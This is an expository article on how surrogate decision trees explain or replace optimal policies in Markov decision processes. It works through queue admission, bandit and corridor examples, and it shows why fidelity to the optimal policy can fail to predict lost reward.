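# Surrogate decision trees as explanations of optimal policies, and when they mislead

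## What does it mean to explain an optimal policy with a decision tree?

A surrogate decision tree is a short chart of yes/no tests that imitates the choices of a more complicated decision rule. Researchers in operations research and machine learning use such trees to understand optimal policies, which are rules that give the best available action in every situation a mathematical model allows for. An algorithm can compute an optimal policy for admitting jobs to a server, routing calls or rationing ventilators, but the result is often a huge table or a neural network that no one can read.

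In *Mining Optimal Policies* (2020), Bravo and Shaposhnik proposed applying machine learning to optimal policies to discover their structure. Critics respond that a readable tree may mislead. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should build inherently interpretable models, whose restricted form lets a person follow them directly. She was criticizing post hoc explanation, which means explaining a finished opaque model with a second, simpler one. Judging this dispute requires knowing what an optimal policy is and what people intend to do with the tree.

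### A queue with a gate

A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated decisions using a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward or cost at every step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

Admission to a queue is a standard example, and *Lecture notes Stochastic Optimization* (Koole, 2006) lists it first among typical problems. Jobs arrive at a single server, and a controller admits or rejects each one. Rejecting a job loses business, but admitting it lengthens the queue.

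The following version is small enough to solve on paper. Its rewards are invented, and its transitions are like those in one of Koole's exercises. The state $s$ is the number of jobs in the system, from 0 to 4. At each step the controller sets a gate to admit or reject. Then, with equal probability, either a job arrives or the server finishes a job, if there is one. Each admitted job adds 5 to the reward, and each job in the system subtracts 1 per step. At four jobs the system is full, so the gate stays set to reject.

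Comparing policies takes a single number for a whole stream of future rewards. The usual device is to multiply a reward that lies $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. For the queue, take 0.9. (Queueing theorists often maximise the long-run average reward instead, as Weber, Bušić and Zhu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Regret Bounds for Admission Control*, do. The machinery is much the same.)

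The value $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can earn from state $s$. The action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally ever after. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the two together:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

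Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state. A single policy can do this for all states at once. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) restates this standard result, which means that doing well from an empty queue doesn't require doing worse from a full one.

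In the queue, the gate matters only if a job arrives. Subtracting one action value from the other shows that the optimal policy admits a job when $5 > 0.9\,[V^*(s) - V^*(s+1)]$, that is, when the fee is larger than the discounted drop in value from one more job.

That would give the answer if we knew $V^*$, but $V^*$ appears on both sides of the Bellman equation. Value iteration therefore starts with a guess of zero for every state, puts the guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as Chi and colleagues explain.

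In the queue, the first round admits wherever there is room, because a guess of zero amounts to ignoring the future. In the seventh round the gate closes at three jobs. In the ninth it closes at two, and there it stays. The values take longer to settle: after nine rounds the estimate for an empty queue is 9.09, against a true 10.47. The final table is this:

| Jobs in system | $Q^*$ if admit | $Q^*$ if reject | $V^*$ | Optimal action |
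|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.47 | 9.42 | 10.47 | admit |
| 1 | 7.24 | 6.97 | 7.24 | admit |
| 2 | 2.15 | 2.29 | 2.29 | reject |
| 3 | −4.06 | −3.58 | −3.58 | reject |
| 4 | (full) | −10.20 | −10.20 | reject |

### How a complete table can be a black box

Nothing in this table is secret. Anyone can check each entry against the Bellman equation, and five rows are easy to take in.

Real problems are harder because the number of states multiplies with every feature the state has to record, which has been known since Bellman as the curse of dimensionality. Ten features with ten levels each give ten billion states, and Koole estimates that storing one number for each takes about 100 gigabytes of memory. The number of actions multiplies too. In Weber and colleagues' model, jobs come in $m$ classes and an action is the set of classes to let in, so every state has $2^m$ possible actions, or 1,024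 for ten classes.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines a black box as a predictive model that is proprietary or whose calculations are too complicated for a human to understand. A table of ten billion rows is a black box because of its size, even though every entry is known. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) uses the term this way. It points out that algorithms can often compute an optimal policy efficiently, but the policy may have no structure that medical staff could apply or the public could debate.

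Even the five-row table omits the reasons for the actions it lists. For the third job, the last column contains only the word "reject". The policy rejects this job because accepting it would lower the value of the system by a discounted 5.28, and the fee is only 5. The 5.28 comes from $V^*(2)$ and $V^*(3)$, each of which depends on the values of its neighbours, and so on through the whole system.

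Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* that the field has no precise definition of interpretability, and that people use the word both for understanding the cause of a decision and for being able to predict what a model will do. A tree fitted to the last column of the table can help a great deal with prediction, but readers need their own understanding of queues to see what causes the decisions.

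### Fitting the tree

A decision tree applies a sequence of yes/no tests to features of the state until it reaches a leaf, which names an action. Its depth is the largest number of tests on any path. A tree of depth 3 has at most seven tests and eight leaves, so a person can work through it by hand. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, call this property simulatability and give it as a main reason for using small trees.

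The standard way to grow a tree is CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. The analyst lists states, each with the action that the optimal policy takes there, and CART fits a classifier that predicts the action from the state's features. It tries every feature and threshold, and keeps the test that splits the states into the two most uniform groups. A common measure of uniformity is Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each action in a group. It is zero when all the states in the group share an action. CART then splits each group the same way until the groups are uniform or the tree reaches its depth limit. Each leaf takes the majority action of the states in it.

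For the queue, this takes one step. The optimal policy admits in two of the five states and rejects in three, which gives an impurity of 0.48. A cut between one job and two reduces the average impurity to zero, while the next best cut, between two jobs and three, leaves it at 0.27. CART therefore returns a tree of depth 1 that admits when there are fewer than two jobs and otherwise rejects, which exactly reproduces the optimal policy.

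Two features of CART matter in larger problems. First, it is greedy, meaning it chooses each test in turn and never revises it. Grand-Clément and colleagues remark that such heuristics cope well with large data but often return suboptimal trees. Second, it uses only the labels and ignores the rewards, so a state in which the wrong action would be ruinous counts as much as one in which the two actions are nearly tied.

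The usual score for a surrogate tree is its fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the original policy. The definition must also specify which states are counted. Suppose the analyst's list omits the state with two jobs. Common software splits midway between neighbouring values, here one and three, and sends ties to the lower side. The resulting tree would admit at two jobs or fewer, whereas the optimal policy admits only at one or fewer.

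The tree's fidelity is 100% on the four states in the list and 80% on all five states. For somebody watching the queue, the relevant fidelity is weighted by occupancy, which is how often a policy visits each state. Under the optimal policy, the system spends a third of its time at each of zero, one and two jobs, and never goes above two once it is in that range. Weighted by this occupancy, the tree's fidelity is 67%.

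### Describing the policy or replacing it

What harm does the faulty tree do? That depends entirely on what people use it for.

If the optimal policy keeps running the gate and the tree is only posted as a notice describing it, the system still earns the optimal 10.47 from an empty start. But the notice is false. A customer who arrives to find two jobs in the system reads that the gate will open, but it stays shut. An auditor who checks the notice for fairness, or an engineer who uses it to look for faults, is studying a policy that the system doesn't use.

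If the tree is instead used to control the gate, as a tree policy, the notice becomes perfectly true because the tree is the policy. But admitting the third job lowers the expected discounted reward, starting from empty, from 10.47 to 10.20. This is a performance loss of 0.27, or about 2.5%.

These are separate risks, and fidelity measures only the risk of a false description, and only over the chosen states. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports figures from two Atari games, where the original policies were neural networks trained by trial and error. In one game, a logistic regression, another simple kind of surrogate, agreed with its network 82.9% of the time but played badly. In the other, a decision tree agreed with its network only 54.7% of the time but scored slightly higher than the network. A surrogate can't outperform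 a truly optimal policy, but it can perform equally well while often choosing different actions in states where several are equally good.

Some recent work measures reward and action agreement separately. *ReShap* (2026) reports both for its surrogates. *ORCAID* (2026), which handles continuous actions such as forces, compares the surrogate's reward with the original policy's and separately computes the squared error between their actions.

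The wider debate often doesn't distinguish between using a tree to describe a policy and using it to replace one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a surrogate model as an interpretable "substitute" for an agent's opaque policy, which could mean either. Mern and colleagues build trees that branch on future actions instead of features of the state, and offer the same tree both as a forecast of what a policy will do and as a constraint on what it may do. Grand-Clément and colleagues call Bravo and Shaposhnik's trees potentially misleading, which sounds like a complaint about description, but their reason is that the trees may not perform as well as the optimal policy, which is a complaint about replacement.

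A pole-balancing task shows why it matters whether a tree is meant to replace a policy or explain it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) has "explainable" in its title, but its stated primary goal is to replace a neural network with a tree, without loss of control quality, in keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. The network applies finely graded forces. The tree has only a few force levels, one per leaf, so the control signal chatters, switching rapidly between them. An engineer who plans to install the tree needs to know whether the hardware can tolerate the chatter. But if the engineer plans to keep the network and use the tree to understand it, the chatter misrepresents how the network behaves, even if the tree balances the pole well.

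If a tree performs worse than the optimal policy, it must choose a different action in some state where the choice affects performance, so it is also an imperfect description of the policy. A tree that performs equally well may or may not describe the policy accurately.

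## What can a tree reveal about the best policy for a queue or a bandit?

Fernanda Bravo and Yaron Shaposhnik were modelling admissions for a major hospital in the Boston area when, as they recall in a note on *Mining Optimal Policies*, the model became too complex to solve easily with algebra. A computer could still produce numerical solutions, but they wanted insight into simple policies that people could use in practice, so they thought of applying machine learning to the solutions. The hospital problem became a separate project, and the 2020 paper is about this use of machine learning.

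In *Mining Optimal Policies*, Bravo and Shaposhnik tried the idea on four standard problems. For inventory management and admission control, they identified optimal threshold policies, which switch actions when a quantity crosses a fixed level. For multi-armed bandits, where a decision maker repeatedly chooses among options with changing rewards, they identified index policies, which score each option and pick the highest. This led them to a new, efficient algorithm for computing the scores. For revenue management, where a seller decides which requests to accept as capacity runs out, they developed new heuristics.

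Theorists already knew the structure of the best policy for three of these problems. The paper's reference list includes Herbert Scarf's 1960 report on inventory, Bruce Miller's 1969 article on queues with several classes of customer, and the 1974 paper by Gittins and Jones that introduced the bandit index. Recovering known structure is a sensible first test, because a method that fails it would be no use on new problems. Passing is weaker evidence about problems like the hospital's, where nobody knows whether the best policy has a pattern or what it would be.

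### An objection about guarantees

Grand-Clément and colleagues, whose own algorithm restricts the policy to trees from the start, cite Rudin in support of their objection that nothing guarantees equal performance. Fitting a tree does indeed guarantee nothing. But Bravo and Shaposhnik start from a solved problem, so the optimal policy is there to compare with. An analyst can check the tree against every row of the table. The analyst can also work out exactly what the tree would earn if it made the decisions. Write $T(s)$ for the action that the tree chooses in state $s$. The tree's value $V^T$ satisfies the Bellman equation with the maximum removed:

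$$V^T(s) = r(s,T(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,T(s))\, V^T(s').$$

This calculation involves solving a set of linear equations with one unknown per state, an easier problem than the one the computer has already solved. In the five-state queue, it shows the faulty tree's 2.5% loss. The criticism is fair when an analyst skips the calculation, but the method doesn't require skipping it.

The objection is stronger for cases the solved table doesn't cover. Suppose an analyst solves a model of a 20-bed ward, reads a pattern off the tree and recommends it for 200 beds. If the larger model is too big to solve, there is no optimal table to check the pattern against, so it remains a conjecture. The revenue management heuristics also need their own evidence of performance, since a heuristic comes with no proof that it is optimal. The hospital project was meant to find policies for use, so a loss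 in performance would have mattered to patients.

The objection is therefore fair when someone installs a tree without checking it, but rather unfair when someone uses a tree to guess at a theorem. Citing Rudin is also a little awkward, since she was working with both authors at about this time. In *Simple Rules for Predicting Congestion Risk in Queueing Systems*, Bravo, Rudin and colleagues (2019) looked for readable rules that predict when an intensive care unit is likely to become congested. In *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023) built explanations of single predictions that must agree with all of a model's past predictions. An analyst could hold a rule about a policy to the same standard and reject it if any state in the solved table is an exception.

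### When one cut is enough

For some problems a theorem supplies the missing guarantee. In 1969 the operations researcher Pinhas Naor studied a single-server queue with random arrivals and service times. Each customer gains a reward $R$ from being served and loses $C$ for every unit of time in the system, and the server completes $\mu$ customers per unit of time on average. A customer who finds $n$ others there expects to stay for $(n+1)/\mu$, and so does well to join if

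$$R \ge \frac{C(n+1)}{\mu}.$$

Customers who consider only their own benefit join a queue when its length is below a threshold. They join too readily, because they ignore the delay they impose on people who arrive later. Naor showed that the policy with the greatest total benefit also uses a threshold, which is the same or lower. A tree with a single test on the queue's length reproduces either policy exactly.

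In the five-state queue, a threshold appears because the discounted drop in value that the fee of 5 must exceed grows with each job. The drop is 2.91 for the first job, 4.46 for the second, 5.28 for the third and 5.96 for the fourth, so it passes the fee at the third job and stays above it.

*A Structure-aware Online Learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that a threshold policy is optimal when the choice is between staying in state $i$ and collecting a reward $r$ while moving up to state $i+1$. The key step is that $V(i+1) - V(i)$ never increases with $i$. Staying put is optimal when $r + V(i+1) \le V(i)$, so once this holds in one state, it holds in every higher state. The paper's learning algorithm searches only among threshold policies, so it converges faster than general methods that search all policies.

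An optimal admission policy can stay simple even with several classes of customer. Suppose ten classes differ only in the fee they pay. Admitting a job then costs the system the same amount whichever class it comes from, so each state has a cutoff fee, and the controller should admit the classes that pay more than that. At most eleven of the 1,024 possible sets of admitted classes can therefore appear in the optimal policy. If the cutoff also rises with the length of the queue, a tree that tests only the length needs at most eleven leaves.

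In Scarf's inventory problem, how simple the tree looks depends on how the analyst labels the actions. When every order carries a fixed charge, the best policy under standard assumptions is to wait until stock falls below a level $s$ and then order enough to bring it up to a level $S$. Suppose $s = 4$, $S = 10$, and stock comes in whole units. The best order is then 10 units when stock is zero, 9 when it is one, 8 when it is two, 7 when it is three, and nothing when it is four or more. An exact tree needs five leaves if the labels are order quantities, but the same policy needs only two if the labels are "order up to 10" and "order nothing".

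### The index for bandits

In the classic bandit problem, each option, called an arm, has its own state. At each step, the decision maker plays one arm and collects a reward that depends on that arm's state. That state then changes at random, while the states of the other arms stay the same. An arm might be a research project or a job waiting for a machine.

The Gittins index of an arm in state $x$ is the best reward per unit of discounted time that one can get by playing that arm alone and stopping at a well-chosen moment:

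$$G(x) = \max_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r(x_t) \,\middle|\, x_0 = x\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t \,\middle|\, x_0 = x\right]}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the arm's state after $t$ plays, and $\tau$ is the stopping time, which may depend on the arm's history up to then.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an untested arm gives a reward of 2 on the first play, which reveals whether the arm is good or bad. The two are equally likely. A good arm gives 10 on every later play, and a bad one gives nothing. The best plan is to play once, then continue forever if the arm is good and stop if it is bad. The expected discounted reward is $2 + \tfrac12 \times 90 = 47$ and the expected discounted playing time is $1 + \tfrac12 \times 9 = 5.5$, so the index is their ratio, about 8.55. A player should therefore try this arm even if another arm gives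 a certain 8 every time. The first play will probably look like a mistake to anyone watching, since it gives up 8 to collect 2, but it is worthwhile because the player can leave if the arm is bad.

Gittins's theorem is that playing the arm with the highest index at every step is optimal. Richard Weber gave a proof in 1992 that needs almost no algebra. In it, a casino charges for each play and initially sets each arm's charge equal to its index, so a gambler who plays only one arm and stops at the best moment breaks even. If the arm's index later drops below the charge, the casino cuts the charge to the new index, which makes the gambler just willing to continue. If the index rises, the casino leaves the charge alone.

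At these prices, the gambler cannot make an expected profit by switching between arms. The expected discounted reward of any policy is therefore at most the expected discounted total of the charges paid. Each arm's charge can only fall, and how it falls depends only on that arm's history, so a policy changes only the order in which the gambler pays the charges. Because of discounting, the total is largest when the gambler always pays the highest charge available.

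The index rule does this. It also breaks even, because it never leaves an arm while the arm's index is above its charge. It therefore earns the largest total that any policy could pay in charges, and no policy can earn more than that.

The theorem makes the problem much smaller. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) calls the combined state of all the arms a multi-state, and describes the key result as allowing us to consider only rules that assign one number to each state of each arm. Ten arms with ten states each have ten billion multi-states, but such a rule needs only 100 numbers.

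With two arms, a tree needs only one split if it can test the difference between their indices. With many arms, a tree is a poor way to write down the rule "play the arm with the highest index". If each test compares two indices, finding the highest of ten takes at least nine tests on every path, because nine arms must each lose a comparison. The tree therefore has at least $2^9 = 512$ leaves. This may be why the reference list of *Mining Optimal Policies* includes papers on learning to rank, a branch of machine learning that fits scores to data about which item should come first.

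### Nineteen leaves or two

The same trouble arises with only two queues. Suppose one server handles both, each queue has between 1 and 10 jobs, and the policy is to serve queue 1 if it is at least as long as queue 2. A tree that tests one queue's length at a time needs 19 leaves to reproduce this rule, which most people would call simple.

Each state can be written as (length of queue 1, length of queue 2). Tests such as "is queue 1 at most 4?" restrict each length to a range, so the states in any leaf form a rectangle on the grid. If the diagonal states (3, 3) and (7, 7) shared a leaf, its rectangle would also contain (3, 7). But the policy serves queue 1 in both diagonal states and queue 2 in (3, 7), and each leaf assigns only one action, so the two diagonal states can't share a leaf. The same argument applies to any two diagonal states, so the ten of them need ten separate leaves.

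Queue 2 is longer by exactly one job in nine states, from (1, 2) to (9, 10). Each needs its own leaf. If (3, 4) and (7, 8) shared one, for example, it would also contain (7, 4), where the policy serves queue 1. These nine leaves must be separate from the first ten because the action is different, so the tree needs at least 19 leaves.

Nineteen leaves are also enough. The tree first tests whether queue 2 has at most one job, and if so, the server takes queue 1. If not, the tree tests whether queue 1 has at most one job, and if so, the server takes queue 2. Both tests repeat with two jobs, then three, and so on up to nine. The only state left is (10, 10), where the server takes queue 1. The tree has 18 tests and 19 leaves. Arranging the same tests as a binary search reduces the depth from 18 to 5 but doesn't change the number of leaves.

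The tree needs $2n-1$ leaves for queue lengths up to $n$, so it needs 199 for lengths up to 100. Limiting the tree's size doesn't help, because the best tree with one test on one length agrees with the policy in only 75 of the 100 states. But if the analyst adds a column for the length of queue 1 minus the length of queue 2, a single split reproduces the policy exactly on a grid of any size.

If the list of features leaves out the one that matters, the tree may need 19 leaves, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the optimal policy is complicated. A small tree can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a policy look simpler than it is. If the features include $Q^*(s,a_1) - Q^*(s,a_2)$, the difference between the two action values, every optimal policy with two actions becomes a tree with one split. The split is perfectly accurate but doesn't explain the policy, because the difficult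 part is computing the feature.

The Gittins index lies between these extremes. It is simpler because it depends on one arm alone, but each value is the answer to an optimisation problem that few people could solve in their heads. Grand-Clément and colleagues raise a similar concern about index rules for rationing medical care, which often combine survival risk and length of stay into one score. They argue that this can hide the clinical features behind the score and make the rule hard to explain to staff.

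Knowledge of the system can supply better features. Bravo and colleagues wanted to predict which states of a queue soon lead to congestion. For a simple queue with unlimited servers and several classes of user, they showed that linear and quadratic functions of the state approximate the answer. For a large model of an intensive care unit, they concluded that a linear model using features built from queueing models can predict congestion accurately.

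### Slanted boundaries in fluid networks

Another way to deal with slanted boundaries is to let the algorithm find the combinations of features itself. Optimal classification trees with hyperplane splits allow tests such as $2x_1 - 3x_2 \le 5$. A hyperplane is a straight line or flat surface extended to any number of dimensions. Unlike CART, the method tries to optimise the whole tree together. *Optimal Control of Multiclass Fluid Queueing Networks* (Bertsimas and Kim, 2023) applies it to networks in which jobs pass from server to server and change class on the way.

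A fluid model replaces individual jobs and random arrivals with steady flows, like water running between tanks. The controller divides each server's effort among its classes to minimise the total cost of holding fluid until the system is empty. Bertsimas and Kim proved that every such problem has an optimal policy whose boundaries are hyperplanes through the origin. Earlier work had shown this only in special cases.

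The proof uses the fact that, in an optimal solution, a class that runs empty stays empty. An extra unit of class $i$ now adds $c_i T_i$ to the total cost, where $c_i$ is the holding cost per unit of time and $T_i$ is the time until the class runs empty. A server should work on the class where its effort saves the most, after accounting for the cost of the class that the fluid turns into next. It switches when two classes offer equal savings. While the order of events stays the same, the emptying times are linear functions of the amounts of fluid, with no constant term, so the points where two savings are equal form a hyperplane through the origin. Doubling every amount doubles all the times and leaves the choice unchanged.

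A tree with hyperplane splits can therefore represent the policy exactly, but the fitting procedure may not find that tree. A small network with a known solution shows how close it can get. Server 1 must choose between classes 1 and 2, and class 1 fluid goes on to server 2 as class 3. With the parameters used, server 1 should work on class 1 when $x_1 \ge 6x_3$. The tree learned from 1,000 sampled starting states, plus rescaled copies of them, puts the boundary at $x_1 = 5.93x_3 + 0.01$.

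For large amounts of fluid, where the 0.01 hardly matters, this tree makes the wrong choice when $x_1$ is between 5.93 and 6 times $x_3$. This happens in about 0.12% of cases if directions are sampled uniformly, as they are for the paper's starting states. These states lie close to the true boundary, where the two choices are almost equally good, so the errors should have very little effect on performance.

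The larger experiments involved networks of up to 33 servers and 99 classes, and the trees chose the optimal action in every test state. This result is impressive, but it has two limitations. Each test used 2,000 sampled starting states and rescaled copies of them. If a tree erred in 0.12% of states, a test of that size would find no errors about 9% of the time. More importantly, each pattern of empty and non-empty classes was a separate problem with its own tree. The experiments covered three patterns per network, the one with no empty classes and two chosen at random. A network with 99 classes has $2^{99}-1$ patterns, and training a tree for one of them took about two days.

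A tree with few splits can still be hard to interpret. For a network with seven servers and 21 classes, the tree has only four splits, but one of them uses a weighted sum of 16 variables, with weights from about 1.4 to over 14,000. A reader can learn little from that split, but the leaves are more informative. All of them give priority to the same five classes, mostly ones with high holding costs and slow service, and they differ only in whether server 2 works on class 4 or stands idle.

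Bertsimas and Kim suggest that deliberate idleness may make sense even when there is work to do, because class 4 jobs turn into class 7 jobs, so when class 7 already has a long queue, finishing more class 4 jobs only adds to it. Here the tree reduces a problem with 21 variables to the question of why idleness would help, and provides enough information for a person to propose an answer.

When the authors limited each split to a quarter of the variables, the tree for this network shrank to two splits and still chose the right action in 99.8% of test states. The first split compares only classes 4 and 7, which fits their explanation. In the networks with 20 and 33 servers, however, the same limit reduced accuracy to 94%. They didn't report how much worse the networks would run with these more readable trees.

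### Curved boundaries and restless bandits

In a restless bandit, an arm's state can change even when nobody plays it. For example, machines wear out while the repair crew is elsewhere, and an infection spreads in towns that receive no help. Weber's argument fails here because the arms change while they wait. Finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

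Bertsimas, Kim and Niño-Mora (2025), in *Optimal Control of Fluid Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, studied the fluid version. At each moment the optimal policy still ranks the projects by an index, but the index depends on future costs as well as the current state, and the boundaries between actions can curve. They therefore worked out roughly how the index depends on the state and added terms of that form to the data, such as $x_i^2$ or $1/(x_i + k)$ for a constant $k$ taken from the model, so that a split linear in the new terms is curved in the original variables. They call the approach a heuristic because it treats the index's coefficients as fixed, although the true coefficients vary over time.

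In one example, a controller sends incoming fluid to one of two queues, each with unlimited servers, over ten units of time. The optimal policy ignores how full the queues are. It sends everything to queue 2 until time $10 - \ln 9 \approx 7.80$ and to queue 1 after that. With unlimited servers, new fluid never delays what is already there, so the choice depends only on how fast each queue drains, what it costs and how much time is left. The fitted tree was almost identical to this rule. Someone who had only the numerical solution could have learned from the tree that queue lengths were irrelevant, and then looked for the reason.

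They also tested machine maintenance, epidemic control and fisheries problems with five or ten projects. The trees chose the optimal action in 98% to 100% of unseen test cases. When the trees made the decisions, the worst loss in any of 100 test runs per problem was 1.8%. But accuracy was a poor guide to the size of the loss. Among the trees with 98% accuracy, the worst loss was zero, to four decimal places, in one fisheries problem, 1.1% in another and 1.8% in a maintenance problem.

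### From a threshold to a formula

A tree fitted to one solved problem gives a rule with a fixed threshold, such as "admit when there are fewer than two jobs". If the fee or the arrival rate changes, the analyst must solve the problem again and fit another tree. Naor's inequality for the individual customer is easier to reuse, since anyone can put in new values of $R$, $C$ and $\mu$.

Hristov, Bosman and colleagues (2020), in *Deriving Explicit Control Policies for Markov Decision Processes Using Symbolic Regression*, search for such formulas automatically. Symbolic regression starts with random formulas, then repeatedly selects those that best fit the data, with a penalty for length, and combines and alters them. The data come from solving the problem with many different parameters. The method applies only when the optimal policy is a threshold, so one could first fit a tree to check for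 signs of a threshold.

Their main example is a server that first writes each request to a buffer and later clears the buffer in one batch. Large batches save set-up time but make other requests wait. The best batch size depends on the number of requests in the queue, and they know of no exact formula for it. They solved versions with loads from 0.1 to 0.9, and in some runs supplied the load as a ready-made feature because it strongly affects the best policy. They also tried the method on a standard single-server queue with a known formula, to see how closely it could recover that formula.

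Hristov and colleagues report that the resulting policies are near-optimal. When the goal is low cost, they recommend weighting errors by how common the state is, because a mistake in a common state does more damage than the same mistake in a rare one. Ideally each state's weight would be its long-run probability, but that is often hard to compute, so they used simpler weights that shrink as the queue gets longer.

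## Why can a tree that nearly always agrees with the optimal policy perform badly?

Trees with the same fidelity can lose quite different amounts of reward, as the trees for restless bandits did. High fidelity alone doesn't limit how large the loss can be, so a tree can agree with the optimal policy in 99% of states and still earn no reward.

### A corridor with one bend

A robot starts in cell 1 of a 100-cell corridor and earns a reward of 1 if it gets out at the far end. In each cell it can go forward or turn. The corridor bends only in cell 50, so the right action is "turn" in that cell and "forward" in the other 99. The wrong action drives the robot into a wall, which ends the run with no reward. There is no discounting, so the optimal policy has a value of 1.

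The smallest possible tree is a single leaf that always chooses "forward". It agrees with the optimal policy in 99 of the 100 cells, but its value is 0 because the robot hits the wall in cell 50 every time. Weighting the cells by how often a policy visits them doesn't expose the problem. The optimal policy visits every cell exactly once, so weighting by its visits still gives 99% agreement. Weighting by the tree's own visits gives 98%, because the robot reaches only the first 50 cells and the tree disagrees with the optimal policy in one of them.

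CART produces this policy if the analyst allows only one test. Wherever that test splits the corridor, cell 50 shares a leaf with at least 49 cells labelled "forward", so the leaf predicts "forward". With two tests, CART can isolate the bend and match the optimal policy in every cell. The second test raises fidelity by only one percentage point, but it raises the value from 0 to 1. Analysts often prune tests that barely improve accuracy, and pruning this one would return the value to 0.

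### Adding up the loss

Fidelity gives every disagreement the same weight. The performance difference lemma gives the correct weights. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for any two policies, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls it one of the most basic tools in the field. For an optimal policy and a tree $T$ that both start in state $s_0$, it reads

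$$V^*(s_0) - V^T(s_0) = \sum_s d^T(s)\,\bigl[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,T(s))\bigr], \qquad d^T(s) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid T).$$

The bracketed term is the gap in state $s$, the loss from letting the tree choose once and acting optimally afterwards. The weight $d^T(s)$ is the tree's occupancy, the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ when the tree makes every decision. In a run of fixed length without discounting, it is the expected number of visits.

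The lemma follows from considering a policy that lets the tree choose the first $t$ actions and the optimal policy choose the rest. This policy has value $V^*(s_0)$ when $t = 0$, and its value approaches $V^T(s_0)$ as $t$ grows. Increasing $t$ by one gives the tree one more decision, in whatever state it has reached, and leaves all later actions optimal. The expected loss from that decision is the average gap in those states. Adding up the losses from all the steps gives the formula.

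In the corridor, the "forward" tree visits cells 1 to 50 once each. The gap is 0 in the first 49 cells and 1 in cell 50, because the optimal policy would earn 1 from there and the tree's choice earns nothing. The gaps sum to 1, which is the whole value of the run.

The lemma also explains the loss of 0.27 found earlier for the faulty tree in the five-state queue. The tree's only mistake among the states it visits is to admit a job when two are already in the system, where the gap is 0.142. Starting from an empty queue, it makes 1.87 discounted visits to that state, and 1.87 × 0.142 ≈ 0.27. The calculation must use the tree's visits, because the optimal policy makes 2.54 discounted visits to the same state, which would give a loss of 0.36. The tree visits it less often because its extra admissions move the queue up to three jobs.

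One can instead weight states by how often the optimal policy visits them, but then the gaps must come from the tree's action values. Each gap is how much the tree would gain by taking the optimal action once in that state and then following its own policy again. Kakade and Langford call the difficulty with this a measure mismatch. A procedure that improves a policy step by step looks for gains in the states the policy visits now, but the policy's shortfall depends on gains in the states an optimal policy would visit.

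Suppose the corridor has a second bend, in cell 80, so the "forward" tree now has 98% fidelity over the corridor. If an analyst corrects only cell 50, the robot crashes in cell 80 and still earns nothing. Correcting only cell 80 doesn't help either, because the robot never gets there. An analyst who tested the corrections one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

### Disagreements that cost nothing

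Each term in the lemma is a product, so a disagreement does not lower the tree's return if the tree never visits the state or if the gap there is zero. Suppose the original corridor, with its single bend, has a storeroom of 100 cells that no run from the entrance enters. A tree that is right throughout the corridor and wrong throughout the storeroom has 50% fidelity over all 200 cells but still gets the full return of 1.

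Ties between actions have the same effect. Suppose the robot can go forward equally well on the left or the right side of the corridor. The algorithm that computes the optimal policy must still output a table with one action per cell, and it might choose "left" in odd cells and "right" in even ones, apart from the bend. A tree that copies this table exactly needs 100 leaves, because no two neighbouring cells have the same label. A tree that keeps right and turns in cell 50 needs only three leaves and performs just as well, although it agrees with the table in only half the cells.

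When a tree's size is limited, tests used on such irrelevant detail leave fewer for the decisions that affect reward. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, warn that a small tree trained to imitate a complex policy may use its few tests on decisions that a high reward doesn't require. If the three-leaf limit applied to the alternating table, a fitting procedure that counted matching labels would not particularly favor using two tests to isolate the bend, since isolating any other cell could improve the match about as much.

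A policy with higher fidelity can even earn less reward than one with lower fidelity. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) constructed a problem in which the best policy earns $H$ over a run of $H$ steps. One imitator disagrees with it in a share of steps proportional to $1/H$ and earns nothing. Another disagrees in a fixed share of steps, whatever the value of $H$, and falls short of the maximum by less than 1. They call a state critical if the wrong action there loses all later reward, as in cell 50, and their VIPER algorithm gives such states extra weight when it fits a tree.

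### How mistakes compound

The "forward" tree fails in a cell that the optimal policy also visits, so its training examples could have included the right action there. A tree can also fail because one mistake leads to a state the optimal policy never visits. The tree has no training examples from that state, so it is likely to make another mistake.

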